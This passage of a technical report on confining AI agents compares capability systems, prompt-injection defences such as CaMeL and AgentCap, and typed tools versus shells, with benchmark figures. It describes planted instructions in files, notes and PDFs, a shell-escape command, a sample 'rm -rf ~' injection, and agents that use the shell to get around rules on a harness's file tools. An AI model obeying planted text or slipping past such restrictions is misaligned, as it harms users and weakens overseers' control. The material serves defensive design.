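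*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) closed off this second route in FreeBSD, an operating system descended from Unix. A process enters capability mode with one system call, `cap_enter`, and neither it nor any process it starts can leave. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that depend on global names, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The process can use only the descriptors it already holds and any that other processes send it.

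An ordinary file descriptor grants too much access for this purpose. For example, a process with a read-only descriptor could still change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore wraps the descriptor in a capability that carries a set of rights chosen from about 60. A process can make a copy of the capability with fewer rights, but not one with more.

A directory's descriptor gives access to the files beneath it. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, a process can use it to open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`. Capsicum rejects every path that contains `..`, even a harmless one, because if it allowed some, two cooperating processes could move directories during the check and reach files outside the permitted one.

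Programmers had to change existing programs to use capability mode, and the effort varied:

- `tcpdump`, which captures and displays network traffic, needed two extra lines for basic protection and about ten for tighter limits. It opens what it needs at the start and then only reads and prints.
- `gzip` needed 409 lines, 16% more code, because the researchers had to separate the part that opens files from the part that compresses them.
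- Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, needed about 100 lines, since Google had already divided it into separate processes. Its Windows sandbox took more than 22,000.

Small changes still caused surprises. `tcpdump` stopped translating network addresses into names because the library code for this didn't open a settings file until it was needed, and by then the process was in capability mode. The researchers fixed this by using a separate program for the lookups. They also initially forgot to pass the user's chosen compression level to the confined part of the new `gzip`, which made it seem faster than the old one. After they corrected this, confinement added a fixed 2.4 milliseconds to each run.

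### A shell language with declared needs

Capsicum helps a programmer confine one program, but a shell script may start dozens of programs. *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) presents a scripting language in which each script declares the capabilities it needs. The language replaces shell scripts but not the interactive shell.

Most SHILL scripts have no ambient authority and can't open a file by its name. They receive capabilities as arguments, and a contract at the top of each script specifies the kind of capability each argument must be and the operations the script may perform on it. A second kind of script runs with the user's authority and turns file names into capabilities, but it can do little else. The user can check this short script and the contract without reading the rest of the code.

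SHILL enforces the contract while the script runs. If a script tries to read a file that its contract only lets it add to, SHILL stops it and reports which part broke the contract. When a script starts an ordinary program, SHILL runs that program in a sandbox limited to the script's capabilities.

One of the case studies is a script that grades students' programming homework. It has to compile and run a student's code, which might try to copy someone else's answer or alter the tests. The contract lets the script read one student's submission and the tests, create subfolders in one folder, write the grade to a log, and use what it needs to run the compiler. The script can't access the network or other students' work. The student's program inherits these limits, so whoever writes the script doesn't have to anticipate each way of cheating. Another case study downloads, compiles and installs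 software, which is a common job for coding agents.

Course notes on SHILL from UC San Diego's *Building Secure Systems using Programming Languages and Analysis* attribute most of its performance overhead to checking contracts, though starting up and creating sandboxes are also slow. The notes also describe the scripts that run with the user's authority as "not tiny", and say nobody had studied how often people make mistakes in them or in the contracts. Such mistakes can give a script more access than its author intended.

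### Deleting the logs with one directory

With Capsicum, a harness could run Dana's log cleanup like this:

1. The harness, which has Dana's authority, opens `/home/dana/app/logs` and receives descriptor 4.
2. It limits the descriptor to listing the directory, checking the age of files and removing them.
3. It starts a cleanup program in capability mode with this descriptor and a channel for printing results.
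4. The program lists the directory, picks out the log files older than 30 days and removes them.

| What the program tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove `old.log` through descriptor 4 | Succeeds |
| Remove `../../photos/cat.jpg` through descriptor 4 | Fails, because the path contains `..` |
| Open `/home/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Fails, because the path is a global name |
| Connect to a web server | Fails, because the address is a global name |
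| Read the text of `old.log` | Fails, because the descriptor lacks that right |

The last row has a useful side effect. The cleanup program can delete a log in which someone has planted an instruction, but it can't read the instruction or pass it to the model.

A contract in the style of SHILL would express the same limits in a form that Dana could check before the run:

```
delete_old_logs :
  {logs : dir(+contents, +lookup, +stat, +unlink)} → void
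```

The script receives one directory, called `logs`. It may list the directory's contents, look up items in it, check their details and remove them, and it returns nothing. An unset variable can't turn this cleanup into `rm -rf /*`, because the script has no way to refer to the top of the filesystem.

The directory capability permits the removal of any file in the folder, not just those older than 30 days, so a cleanup program with a faulty date test could still delete this morning's logs. The program could also delete the wrong file because the usual system call removes files by name. If a server replaces `app.log` with a new file just after the program has checked the old one's age, the program deletes the new file. Moore and colleagues added a system call that removes a name only if it still refers to the file that the program examined.

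### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, an agent design that separates the user's instructions from untrusted data by dividing the work between two models.

Suppose Dana asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The first model reads only her request and writes a short program that fetches the meeting notes, has the second model find Bob's address and the document's name in them, and sends the document. The second model has no tools and can't change the program, which was written before it read the notes, so a line planted in the notes can't add a step that deletes Dana's files.

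The planted line could still change a value, such as Bob's address. To handle this, CaMeL attaches a capability to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Ordinary code carries these records through the program and checks them before each tool call. If the document is private and the address in the notes belongs to someone who isn't allowed to read it, CaMeL can block the email or ask Dana. These capabilities work more like labels than Hardy's do, since holding one doesn't give a program the right to do anything.

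CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In exchange for this small loss, CaMeL guarantees that its policies hold, whether or not a model notices an attack. But the guarantee is only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write. The design is also awkward for requests such as "do what Alice asks in her email", because the first model has to write the program without reading the email.

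### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, which the study calls capability gating. By default, none checks whether a particular call, with the values the model supplied, is authorised.

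This repeats the compiler's mistake. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain received a fixed piece of model output containing a request to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The agent had the payout tool and the account number was in the right format, so LangChain used the merchant's authority to switch to the account the attacker had supplied.

With ScopeGate, the study's remedy, a human operator lists the permitted tools, argument values and maximum payments in advance, and ordinary code checks every call against that list. Certain calls must also carry a key that prevents accidental repeats. The agent doesn't receive a capability that it could hold, narrow or pass on. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the list may come from a model, even indirectly, because an instruction that corrupts the call could then corrupt the list too.

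ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why each call was refused. In one set of tests, it also allowed all ten legitimate calls. The prepared attacks had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which approved a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". Checking whether this value exceeds the limit returns false, so the payment passed. The tests give good reason to think the code now enforces its list, but a business that takes on new suppliers every week would also need a safe way to keep the list up to date.

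### Three kinds of grant for agents

Three other designs give an agent a separate grant for each piece of work. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a signed token for an approved tool call. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, whose short-lived grants, called leases, record who chose each detail of an action. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that hand parts of a job to other agents.

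| | AgentCap | IntentCap | DelegateGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a grant contains | Agent, session, action, resource, stated purpose, expiry time and number of calls | Operation, object, arguments, expiry time, number of uses and how far an agent may pass it on | Holder, purpose, kinds of data, operations, destinations and how far an agent may pass it on |
| Who issues it | A policy engine, under rules that a developer wrote | A model proposes it, and ordinary code accepts or refuses it | A trusted program, from a template for the task |
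| How it narrows | A second agent gets the same action and resource, with no more time or calls | It stays within what the user selected or approved, and each handover narrows it further | A second agent gets no purpose, data, operation or destination that the first one lacked |

AgentCap's rule for sending money shows how narrow a token can be. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and the new token allows one payment within 30 seconds. If the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction record that the agent read, the policy engine does not issue the token. The program that checks a token also checks which agent is presenting it, so a copied token is of little use to a thief. This is one answer to the old objection that capabilities that are only strings can be copied.

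Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on a second set of planted instructions, InjecAgent.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without → with AgentCap | User's tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
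| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Some of the remaining attacks only required the agent to write something in its reply, which no check on tool calls can stop. The others used arguments or text sources that the policy had failed to mark as sensitive. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent, the system in which a model writes the rules for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, agents completed 59.6% of tasks under attack with Progent and 74.9% with AgentCap, largely because Progent's rules blocked values that its model had not allowed for. But AgentCap had an advantage because the researchers wrote its policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas a company has to write its rules before it sees the requests.

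IntentCap separates trusted from untrusted sources more systematically. Suppose a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract their tables into spreadsheets and open an issue (a public note about a problem or task) in a GitHub repository that the user names. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. IntentCap assigns each detail of the action to one of four sources: the user, the workflow's instructions, the tool's own description, or what the agent finds as it works. Only the user may choose the repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the spreadsheets and part of the issue's text, but a lease that took its repository from a PDF would fail the check.

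Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying recorded events from several benchmarks. It accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 security-sensitive events. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This is good evidence that the checker blocks unsafe actions because it keeps the sources separate. The researchers have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a running agent, or whether an attacker could make the system attribute text to the wrong source.

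DelegateGuard's main example is an agent that summarises a confidential contract and passes the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains a clause instructing the reader to send the confidential terms to an outside web address. The second agent's grant lists the user's reply as the only destination, so DelegateGuard blocks the transfer. If the user cancels the job, every grant that descends from the first one stops working, including those of agents that have not yet started.

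In tests with a small open model, planted instructions led to leaks in 38 of 45 workflows without protection and in nine with it. All the harmless versions of the workflows finished. In a separate simulation of whole workflows, a plain allowlist of destinations leaked as often as DelegateGuard. Capabilities did better than the allowlist in two other situations, when an agent kept working after the user had cancelled the job and when it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten such attempts, while the allowlist blocked none.

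All nine leaks came from a workflow in which the agent had to post a code review on a public page. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of this type can prevent such leaks, because it checks who is acting, for what purpose and where the data is going, but not the contents or length of the message. If it allows a harmless public comment, it must also allow the same agent to post a secret in the same place for the same purpose. A monitor that searched each message for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate workflows. A company that lets agents publish things therefore also needs to check content, and probably needs a person to handle the cases that the check gets wrong.

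### Programs that expect ambient authority

Capabilities have existed since the 1960s, yet most agents still run ordinary shells on ordinary accounts. One reason is that so much existing software is written to open files by name. In SHILL's sandbox, even `cat`, which prints a file, needs eight capabilities for libraries and settings, in addition to those for the program itself, its input and its output. A compiler or a test suite needs many more, and few users could list them.

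SHILL handles this with wrappers. A script can bundle the capabilities a program needs into a "wallet", which library code fills by searching the usual folders and looking up which libraries the program uses. The sandbox still accepts path names for the files it permits, so SHILL could run the existing `find` on Dana's logs, whereas Capsicum would need a cleanup program written or adapted for capability mode. Landlock and namespaces also let old programs run unchanged within a limited set of files.

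A wrapper limits what a program can reach, but it doesn't control which authority the program uses for which purpose. Suppose Tymshare had run the old compiler in a wrapper that allowed access only to the statistics file and the user's own files. The bills would have been safe, but a user could still have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten it because the wrapper allowed it to write there. To prevent that, someone has to rewrite the compiler to use a particular reference for each purpose. The same applies to an agent that holds several grants at once and chooses between them after reading a stranger's text.

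This makes wrappers a good choice for old command-line tools, where the main aim is to limit damage. Rewriting is more worthwhile for the few programs that regularly act for several parties, such as the harness or a service that handles payments.

### From a vague request to precise rights

A capability system enforces exactly what someone granted, so it can work as designed and still do the wrong thing if the grant is bad. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured this by changing only the first grant in DelegateGuard. With a careful grant, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside web address for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. Some grants that were too narrow, such as one that left out the right to send anything, blocked all the legitimate work.

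Requests to agents rarely specify rights. "Delete log files older than 30 days" doesn't say which folder to use or whether to include compressed logs. A model can fill in these details, but its choices then depend on everything it has read. IntentCap allows the model only to propose grants, which must stay within limits that come from the user. This helps only if the user has stated some limits.

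A harness can obtain them without anyone writing a policy by treating the selection of a file as a grant. When Dana picks `app/logs` in a window, she names the folder and shows that she wants the agent to use it, and the harness can turn that action into a capability. She had to identify the folder anyway, so the protection adds almost no work for her. IntentCap follows this approach and derives the user's authority from selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals. Folders that a user shares with Claude Cowork work similarly, although they stay available for more than one action.

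Selecting a folder does not specify whether the agent may delete from it, so Dana must also choose an option such as "read only" or "read and delete". Someone in a hurry may select a whole home directory because it is quicker than finding the right folder. Pasted text is even harder to handle, since the user supplied it but may not have written it. IntentCap's prototype does not let such text determine destinations or approvals. That rule would have blocked the upload of the Amazon keys in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted set-up instructions, provided the system recognised the text as pasted.

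Capabilities work best for recurring jobs with known targets. A company that pays the same suppliers each month can specify the accounts and maximum amounts in advance, and mistakes are expensive enough to justify the effort. For open-ended work, such as getting a failing test to pass, it is more realistic to put the whole project in an ordinary sandbox and use capabilities only for actions that reach outside it.

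## Typed tools, restricted shells and graphical interfaces compared

An agent may need a shell to repair a failing test, but many jobs are narrower. An agent that closes support tickets only has to read a ticket, add a note and change its status, so a developer can give it an interface that does little else. Several kinds of narrower interface existed before agents. They differ in what they can do and in how predictable the effects of an action are.

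### Typed tools and the Model Context Protocol

A typed tool has a fixed purpose and named arguments that ordinary software can check. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent's tools to system calls. In those terms, a shell tool is one call that runs any program, while a typed tool is closer to `unlink`, which removes one named file.

Many typed tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Before then, according to *Governed MCP* (2026), every agent framework had its own format for tools. Under MCP, a program called a server provides the tools, and any compatible harness can use them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits.

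The harness asks the server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema, which formally defines the arguments. A simplified entry for closing a ticket might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "resolve_incident",
  "description": "Mark a support ticket as resolved",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
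      "incident_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^INC[0-9]{7}$"},
      "notes": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 500}
    },
    "required": ["incident_id", "notes"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Software can use this schema to reject a malformed ticket number or an unexpected argument before the tool runs, but it can't check whether `INC0000039` is the ticket the user meant.

According to *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), command-line tools grant full access by default, while MCP tools expose only declared operations. The current specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also lets a server vary its list of tools with the caller's credentials. The server might then omit `resolve_incident` from the list it gives an agent with read-only rights.

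MCP standardises how agents call tools, but it doesn't make the tools safe. *Governed MCP* points out that the specification doesn't require a harness to run a safety check before a call. What a tool can do also depends on the code behind it. Suppose a tool called `search_logs` takes a search pattern, and its developer pastes the pattern into a shell command. The pattern `x; rm -rf ~` would then delete the user's home directory, and a schema that accepts any text would allow it. The developer can prevent this by starting the search program directly, so that no shell interprets the pattern.

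### Restricted shells and Just Enough Administration

A restricted shell keeps the command line but removes some of its features. Bash's restricted mode, often available as `rbash`, stops users from changing directory, starting a program by its full path, redirecting output to a file or changing the list of folders where Bash looks for programs. An administrator puts a few permitted programs in one folder and sets Bash to look only there.

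These restrictions apply only to Bash itself, not to the programs it starts. If `find` is permitted, the command `find . -exec /bin/bash \;` opens an ordinary shell, because Bash doesn't check the path after `-exec`. Many text editors can start a shell too. Restricted shells work better when none of the permitted programs can start other programs the user chooses. One example is Git's `git-shell`, which by default accepts only the commands for transferring code to and from a server.

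PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, allows finer limits because its commands have named parameters. Its Just Enough Administration (JEA) feature lets an administrator create an endpoint, which is a connection point with its own short list of commands. A role file for the endpoint might contain this:

```
VisibleCmdlets = @{
  Name = 'Restart-Service'
  Parameters = @{ Name = 'Name'; ValidateSet = 'Spooler' }
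}
```

Anyone who connects in this role can restart the print service, called Spooler, but no other service. In the usual setup they can't use variables or write scripts, so a checker doesn't have to predict how the shell will rewrite a line. The endpoint can run the commands under a temporary account, so the agent never holds an administrator's password. PowerShell can also save a transcript that names the person who connected and the account that ran the commands.

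The temporary account normally has administrator rights on the machine, so a mistake in the role file can be serious. If the file permits `Start-Process`, which starts any program, or a custom function that runs whatever text it receives, the agent can use those rights for anything. The administrator has to consider everything each permitted command can do, as with `find` in a restricted shell.

### Plans, fixed functions and mouse clicks

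Some programs work out their changes before making any. Terraform, which companies use to set up servers and databases in the cloud, has separate commands for the two steps:

```
terraform plan -out=change.plan
terraform apply change.plan
```

`terraform plan` compares the user's configuration with what exists and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. `terraform apply` can then carry out the saved plan. A company can let an agent create plans with a read-only credential, while a separate service holds the credential for applying them and waits for approval. Applying a saved plan is safer than relying on an ordinary dry run, because after a dry run the program recalculates its changes and may make different ones from those it listed.

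A plan covers only the effects that the program can predict. Terraform can't list some values, such as a new server's address, until it has created the server. A configuration can also include scripts that run during the apply step, and the plan doesn't list what those scripts will do. Some configurations start outside programs during planning, so a company should run the planning step in a sandbox too.

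Another design lets the model write code but gives that code only a fixed set of functions. CaMeL's short programs work this way. An agent that tidies up a support queue could write:

```
for t in list_tickets(status="fixed"):
    resolve_ticket(t.id, notes="User confirmed the fix")
```

If the language offers only these two functions, the code can't open a file or contact another server. A checker can examine each call as it happens and stop the code after, say, twenty closed tickets, although it can't predict how many the loop will close. The language has to reliably restrict the code to these functions. In 2003, Python's developers disabled its module for running restricted code because it had security holes they couldn't readily fix. Starting with a language that has no access to files or the network is safer than trying to remove that access from Python.

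An agent with graphical control receives pictures of the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, so it can use almost any program a person can. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) lists the actions available to its agents on a Linux desktop, including `click(x, y)` and `doubleClick(x, y)`. Some web agents instead choose a button or field by its label, using the page description that browsers provide for screen readers.

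### Closing one ticket

Suppose an agent has fixed a printer and needs to close ticket `INC0000039` on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support. From an open shell, it could send this request, with the login details left out:

```
curl -X PATCH "$URL/api/now/table/incident/$ID" -d @close.json
```

`PATCH` changes part of an existing record. The command's text shows that it will change a ticket, but the ticket's identity is in a variable and the change is in a file. Agents have a practical reason to use a file. In the experiments by Bechard and colleagues, quotation marks in the data kept breaking the agents' commands, and the notes that agents saved for later tasks recommended putting the data in a file. This makes the command more reliable but leaves a text checker less to inspect.

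Four of the narrower interfaces could handle the same job as follows. The JEA command and the planning program are inventions for this example.

| Interface | What the agent sends | What a checker can know before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tool | `resolve_incident` with the ticket number and a note | The operation, the ticket and the full note |
| JEA endpoint | `Close-Ticket -Number INC0000039` | The operation and the ticket, and that the endpoint permits this command |
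| Plan, then apply | A saved plan: "INC0000039, status In Progress → Resolved" | The old and new value of each field the program expects to change |
| Graphical control | `click(1142, 208)` | A position on the screen or, with a screenshot, the label on the button there |

Even the plan would list only the effects that the planning program's developer had included. It could omit that ServiceNow may email the person who reported the problem or start another process when a ticket closes. None of the interfaces shows whether the printer works.

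The click is the hardest to judge. A checker needs the screenshot to know what is at that position, and a pop-up may appear between the screenshot and the click. The button's effect may also depend on earlier actions, because "Resolve" applies to whichever ticket is open.

### Three interfaces on 729 business tasks

Narrow tools help only if the agent can still do its work. Bechard and colleagues tested this with 729 tasks on three platforms: 330 on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab (which hosts software projects) and 207 on ERPNext (which handles a company's orders, stock and accounts). The tasks included creating records, ordering equipment and reading figures from charts. The researchers restored the platform to the same starting state before each task. A program then checked the platform or the agent's answer, so an agent couldn't pass just by reporting success.

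The researchers gave the same four models three kinds of interface. The typed tools came from publicly available MCP servers, which they did not extend. The web agents used a browser, and the terminal agents had a shell and a filesystem. The table shows the success rate and average model cost per task for each combination of model and interface. It also includes a fourth interface that the researchers tried on two of the models.

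| Model | Typed tools | Web browser | Terminal | One general API tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | Not tested |

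For three of the four models, success rates with the terminal and the browser were too close to tell apart, but the browser cost two to six times as much. Agents using typed tools succeeded about half as often as those using either.

The typed tools failed mainly because the right tool often didn't exist. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but none could order from the equipment catalogue, read a chart or do several other jobs, which ruled out 210 of the 330 tasks. One agent that had to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it created a support ticket and failed the task. The terminal agent got several errors on the same task, tried other addresses and placed the order.

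Bechard and colleagues then looked only at the 444 tasks that all three interfaces could handle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, typed tools rose to 51.6%, still well below the terminal's 72.7%. Part of the remaining gap came from tools that left out fields. For example, a tool for creating tickets might accept only a handful of the dozens of fields the platform accepts.

The number of tools mattered less than how general they were. On ERPNext, agents with seven tools that could create, read or update any type of record completed 55.6% of tasks, compared with 67.6% using the terminal. On ServiceNow, agents with the 83 narrow tools completed 11.5%, compared with 73.6% using the terminal.

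No interface was dependable enough to leave unsupervised. ServiceNow's tasks came in 33 types with ten versions each. With Claude Opus 4.6, the web agent completed all ten versions for 48.4% of the types, the terminal agent for 40.6%, and the agent with typed tools for none.

### What one general tool recovered

The terminal agents had both a shell and unrestricted access to the platform's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. To find out which of these mattered, Bechard and colleagues built an agent with a single tool:

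```
api_call(method, path, body, query)
```

Each request's method sets what it does, such as `GET` to read a record or `DELETE` to remove one. The path identifies the record, the body holds any new data, and the query filters the results. The tool adds the login details. The agent using this tool had no shell, files or documentation, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it succeeded on 73.5% of tasks, slightly more than the terminal agent, at about a quarter of the cost.

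Most of the terminal's advantage over typed tools therefore came from letting the agent send any request, not from the shell itself. A shell may still help with jobs this benchmark barely tested, such as updating hundreds of records in one script or filtering a large download before any of it reaches the model. But on this evidence, a company whose agent works with only one platform has little reason to give it a shell.

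The result is less encouraging about typed tools as a safety measure. A typed tool that accepts a general argument brings back most of the risk that narrower tools remove, along with most of the usefulness. `api_call` has a name, a schema and four arguments, yet it can do anything on the platform that its credential permits, including deleting records. A database tool that accepts any query, or a `run_command` tool that accepts any command, has the same problem. Even the web agents in this experiment used typed tools, such as `browser_click`, served through MCP.

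`api_call` still avoids some of the risk because it sends requests to only one platform, so it can't read Dana's SSH keys or delete her photographs. A checker also receives the method and path as separate values, so it doesn't have to interpret quotation marks or variables. A developer could allow every `GET` request but permit `PATCH` only for the status and notes of tickets, which would more or less recreate `resolve_incident`. The main difference is that a general tool allows requests nobody thought of unless a rule forbids them, while a set of narrow tools has no way to make them.

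### Unintended changes

An agent can finish its task and also change something it shouldn't. Bechard and colleagues therefore examined every request to change data in 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 typed-tool runs.

| | Terminal | Typed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one attempted change | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Attempted changes per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Attempts that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
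| Duplicate records, when the task asked for one | 2 of 200 tasks | 0 of 200 |
| Attempted changes when the task asked only for information | 9 of 465 tasks | 2 of 466 |

The terminal agents attempted far more changes, mostly because they retried failed requests. Unrequested changes were rare with both interfaces. The clearest case was a GitLab task to find a news feed's token, in which three of the four models tried to replace the token instead of reading it. One of the two duplicates passed the benchmark's check, which only confirmed that a matching record existed.

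The count of nine for the terminal agents against two for the typed-tool agents suggests that the terminal is riskier, but the difference could easily be chance. The typed-tool agents also completed far fewer tasks and had fewer ways to change anything, which partly explains their low count. The audit covered the requests that agents sent, not the final state of the platform, so it would have missed any changes that ServiceNow made in response. The researchers couldn't include the web agents because submitting a form looks the same as opening a menu in a record of clicks.

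Bechard and colleagues recommend terminal agents but accept that typed tools have "genuine advantages in schema constraints, permission control, and auditability". They add that these advantages last only while the tools cover the work. When agents got around missing tools by creating scripts on ServiceNow's server, they used a typed tool that accepted any program as an argument. The researchers did not test the limits they prefer, narrow credentials and a container, against attacks. They present their results as evidence about success and cost, not as proof that terminal agents are ready to work unsupervised on live systems.

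### Few comparisons measure safety

Most studies that compare interfaces measure success and cost, but *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing login keys. GPT-5 completed 42% of them through a terminal and 21% through a graphical interface. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 65% and 17%.

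The graphical interface looks safer here partly because the agents were bad at using it. When asked to disable a firewall, some opened a web browser or an office program and got stuck. That protection disappears as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 44 percentage points more of the harmful tasks through the graphical interface than the earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro. A graphical desktop also includes a shell unless someone removes it. UI-TARS-1.5, a system built for graphical control, opened a terminal window and typed the command to disable the firewall.

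All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and graphical agents have since become much more competent. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compares graphical and command-line agents on 440 matched tasks. The best graphical agent, using GPT-5.4, completed 59.1%, while the best command-line agent in its original form, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. Tian and colleagues also measured only whether agents obeyed openly harmful requests, so their results are little evidence about honest mistakes or prompt injection.

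Three other studies have results that matter for controlling agents, although they did not set out to measure safety. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) had three models fix software bugs. Giving the models structured tools for searching, viewing and editing files, in addition to a plain shell, left the overall success rate about the same but made success more consistent. For the weakest model, the chance that nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%, and the gains were smaller for stronger models. The agents kept their shell throughout, so the added tools did not limit what they could do.

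A typed tool limits an agent only if the developer also blocks broader access, because agents with a shell often ignore narrower tools. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) connected GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs of a coding task, and the agent used the MCP tools exclusively in only six. Telling agents which interface to use made little difference. After the researchers removed the credentials that let the shell access GitHub, the agent used only the MCP tools in 11 of the 17 later MCP runs with a record of tool calls. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in their damage reports, where agents used the shell to get around rules on a harness's file tools.

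An agent may also behave differently when only the format of its tools changes. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave models the same operations as either MCP tools or text commands. The agents' behaviour diverged in 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs, usually early on. Neither format was better overall. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 20.1% with MCP and 56.7% with commands in a simulated household, but did slightly better with MCP in a simulated shop. A company that replaces a shell with equivalent typed tools should repeat its safety tests, because results from the old interface may no longer apply.

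A more useful safety comparison would give the same agents ordinary work through each interface, plant malicious instructions in what they read, and measure both how many tasks they finish and how much damage they do. Until researchers do this on a large scale, claims that one interface is safer will rest mostly on reasoning about how the interfaces work.

### The designs side by side

Cells marked (M) are based on measurements, and the rest are judgements based on the designs. Success rates are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Bechard and colleagues' 729 tasks, unless the cell lists another test.

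| Design | Reach | Predictability of effect | Quality of the record | Ease of narrowing | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open shell | Anything the account can do | Low | Command text, without the effects of scripts | Hard | 72.7% (M) |
| Narrow typed tools | Listed operations only, with none for 210 of 330 ServiceNow tasks (M) | High | Each operation with its arguments | Easy | 32.9%, or 51.6% where suitable tools existed (M) |
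| One general API tool | Anything the credential allows on one platform | Medium | Each request in full | Medium, with rules on requests | 73.5% (M) |
| Restricted shell | Permitted programs and anything they can start | Depends on the programs | Command text | Easy to start, hard to close every way out | No comparable test |
| JEA endpoint | Permitted commands and values | High | Transcript with user and account | Easy | No comparable test |
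| Plan, then apply | Changes the program can plan | High for the changes listed | The plan and its result | Medium, by refusing kinds of change | No comparable test |
| Code with fixed functions | Any combination of the functions | Medium, because loops and conditions depend on data | The code and every call | Easy | 77% for CaMeL on AgentDojo (M) |
| Graphical control | Anything the user can do on screen | Low | Clicks that don't show their effect (M) | Hard | 72.2% in a web browser (M) |

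The low success rate for narrow tools reflects servers that nobody had adapted to the tasks. A company with a recurring job can do better by building its own tools. It could first let an agent with a general tool do the job on a test copy of the platform, then turn the requests the job needs into typed tools with all the necessary fields. It should also include a tool for reporting that something is missing. The agent that couldn't order an iPad had no such tool, so it filed a support ticket nobody had asked for.

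## Recording what an agent did and undoing it

When an agent files an unwanted support ticket, someone has to find out what it did and reverse it. If the agent used a typed tool, the record of the call is often enough to do both. But a shell command can start dozens of programs, and no single record covers everything from the user's request to the last changed file.

### Four records of one build

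Suppose Dana asks her agent to "run the build" and it runs `cargo build`. As in the earlier example, a malicious build script reads her SSH key and adds a line to her shell settings, but this time it also sends the key to a stranger. Four records of this could exist.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | "Run the build" | How the agent carried it out |
| Tool call and output | `cargo build`, the compiler's messages and an exit code of zero | The build script, which can run without printing anything |
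| Processes and system calls | The script starting, opening the key, writing to `~/.bashrc` and connecting to an outside address | The reason for any of it, and usually the data that the script wrote or sent |
| Resulting changes | New files in the project's `target` folder and a new line in `~/.bashrc` | Which program added the line, and the theft of the key |

The theft shows up only in the system calls, because reading a file doesn't change its contents. If the command had changed something on GitHub, the result would be recorded in GitHub's log, which Dana's employer would have to collect separately.

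A tool call is also weak evidence of what the machine did. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a command in an agent's log may never have run, and that a network connection doesn't identify the agent that asked for it. When several agents work at once, matching their logs to the machine's activity by time alone can attribute an action to the wrong agent. The paper argues that a wrong attribution can do more harm than marking the cause as unknown.

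### Where the records come from

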